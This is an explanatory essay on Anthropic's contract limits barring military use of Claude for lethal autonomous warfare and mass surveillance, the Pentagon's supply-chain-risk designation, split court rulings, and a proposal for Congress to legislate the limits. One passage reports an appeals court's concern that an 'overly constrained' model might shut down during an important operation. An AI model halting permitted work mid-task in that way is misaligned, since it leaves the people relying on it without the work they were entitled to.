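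An AI company can prohibit uses of its model that the law allows. Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon barred the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court opinion on the dispute that followed. In January 2026, Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. In late February, he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused.

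The AI vendor that the three senators accused Hegseth's department of harassing was almost certainly Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that officials had threatened to blacklist the company and to force it to hand over its technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department then ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

The two sides disagreed less about the uses than about who should decide. According to DW, the Pentagon's spokesman said that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But Fortune (2026) pointed out that "autonomous" and "surveillance" can mean different things in practice. Anthropic told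 Fortune that the wording of the Pentagon's proposed compromise would have let the military disregard the safeguards at will.

Courts have split over the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority took seriously the prospect that an "overly constrained" model might shut down during an important operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects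 the full court to rehear the case.

Limits set by the developer have advantages in a secret domain. The company knows its model's weaknesses better than most legislators do, and it can act without waiting for a public scandal. Anthropic says AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. If that is right, its refusal to allow that use was a useful warning to the buyer.

But the limits AI companies set on military use are weak protection. A military can switch to a supplier that sets none, and then the refusal prevents harm only if the replacement is less capable or arrives later. A company can also change its own terms, and Anthropic had already loosened some of its terms for national security customers. Elected governments can fairly object to a private firm deciding how they may defend the country. Refusing is also expensive. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of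 dollars in business, and other developers will have noticed that loss, whether or not the Pentagon meant to punish the company.

Anthropic's limits also barely restricted the use of AI in the worst-rated domain. Two days after the company refused Hegseth's terms, the military used Maven, which had Claude built in, in the first strikes on Iran. Humans approved the targets, so the strikes don't seem to have counted as autonomous under the contract.

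Congress could define the two prohibitions and write them into law. They would then bind every supplier, and no company would have to risk its business to insist on them. If the Pentagon's statements are accurate, the Pentagon would lose little. It might still object that a definition written now could block a defensive system it needs later, such as one that must shoot down missiles faster than a person can react. Congress could allow for that by exempting weapons that fire only at incoming missiles and requiring the military to show inspectors those weapons' logs.
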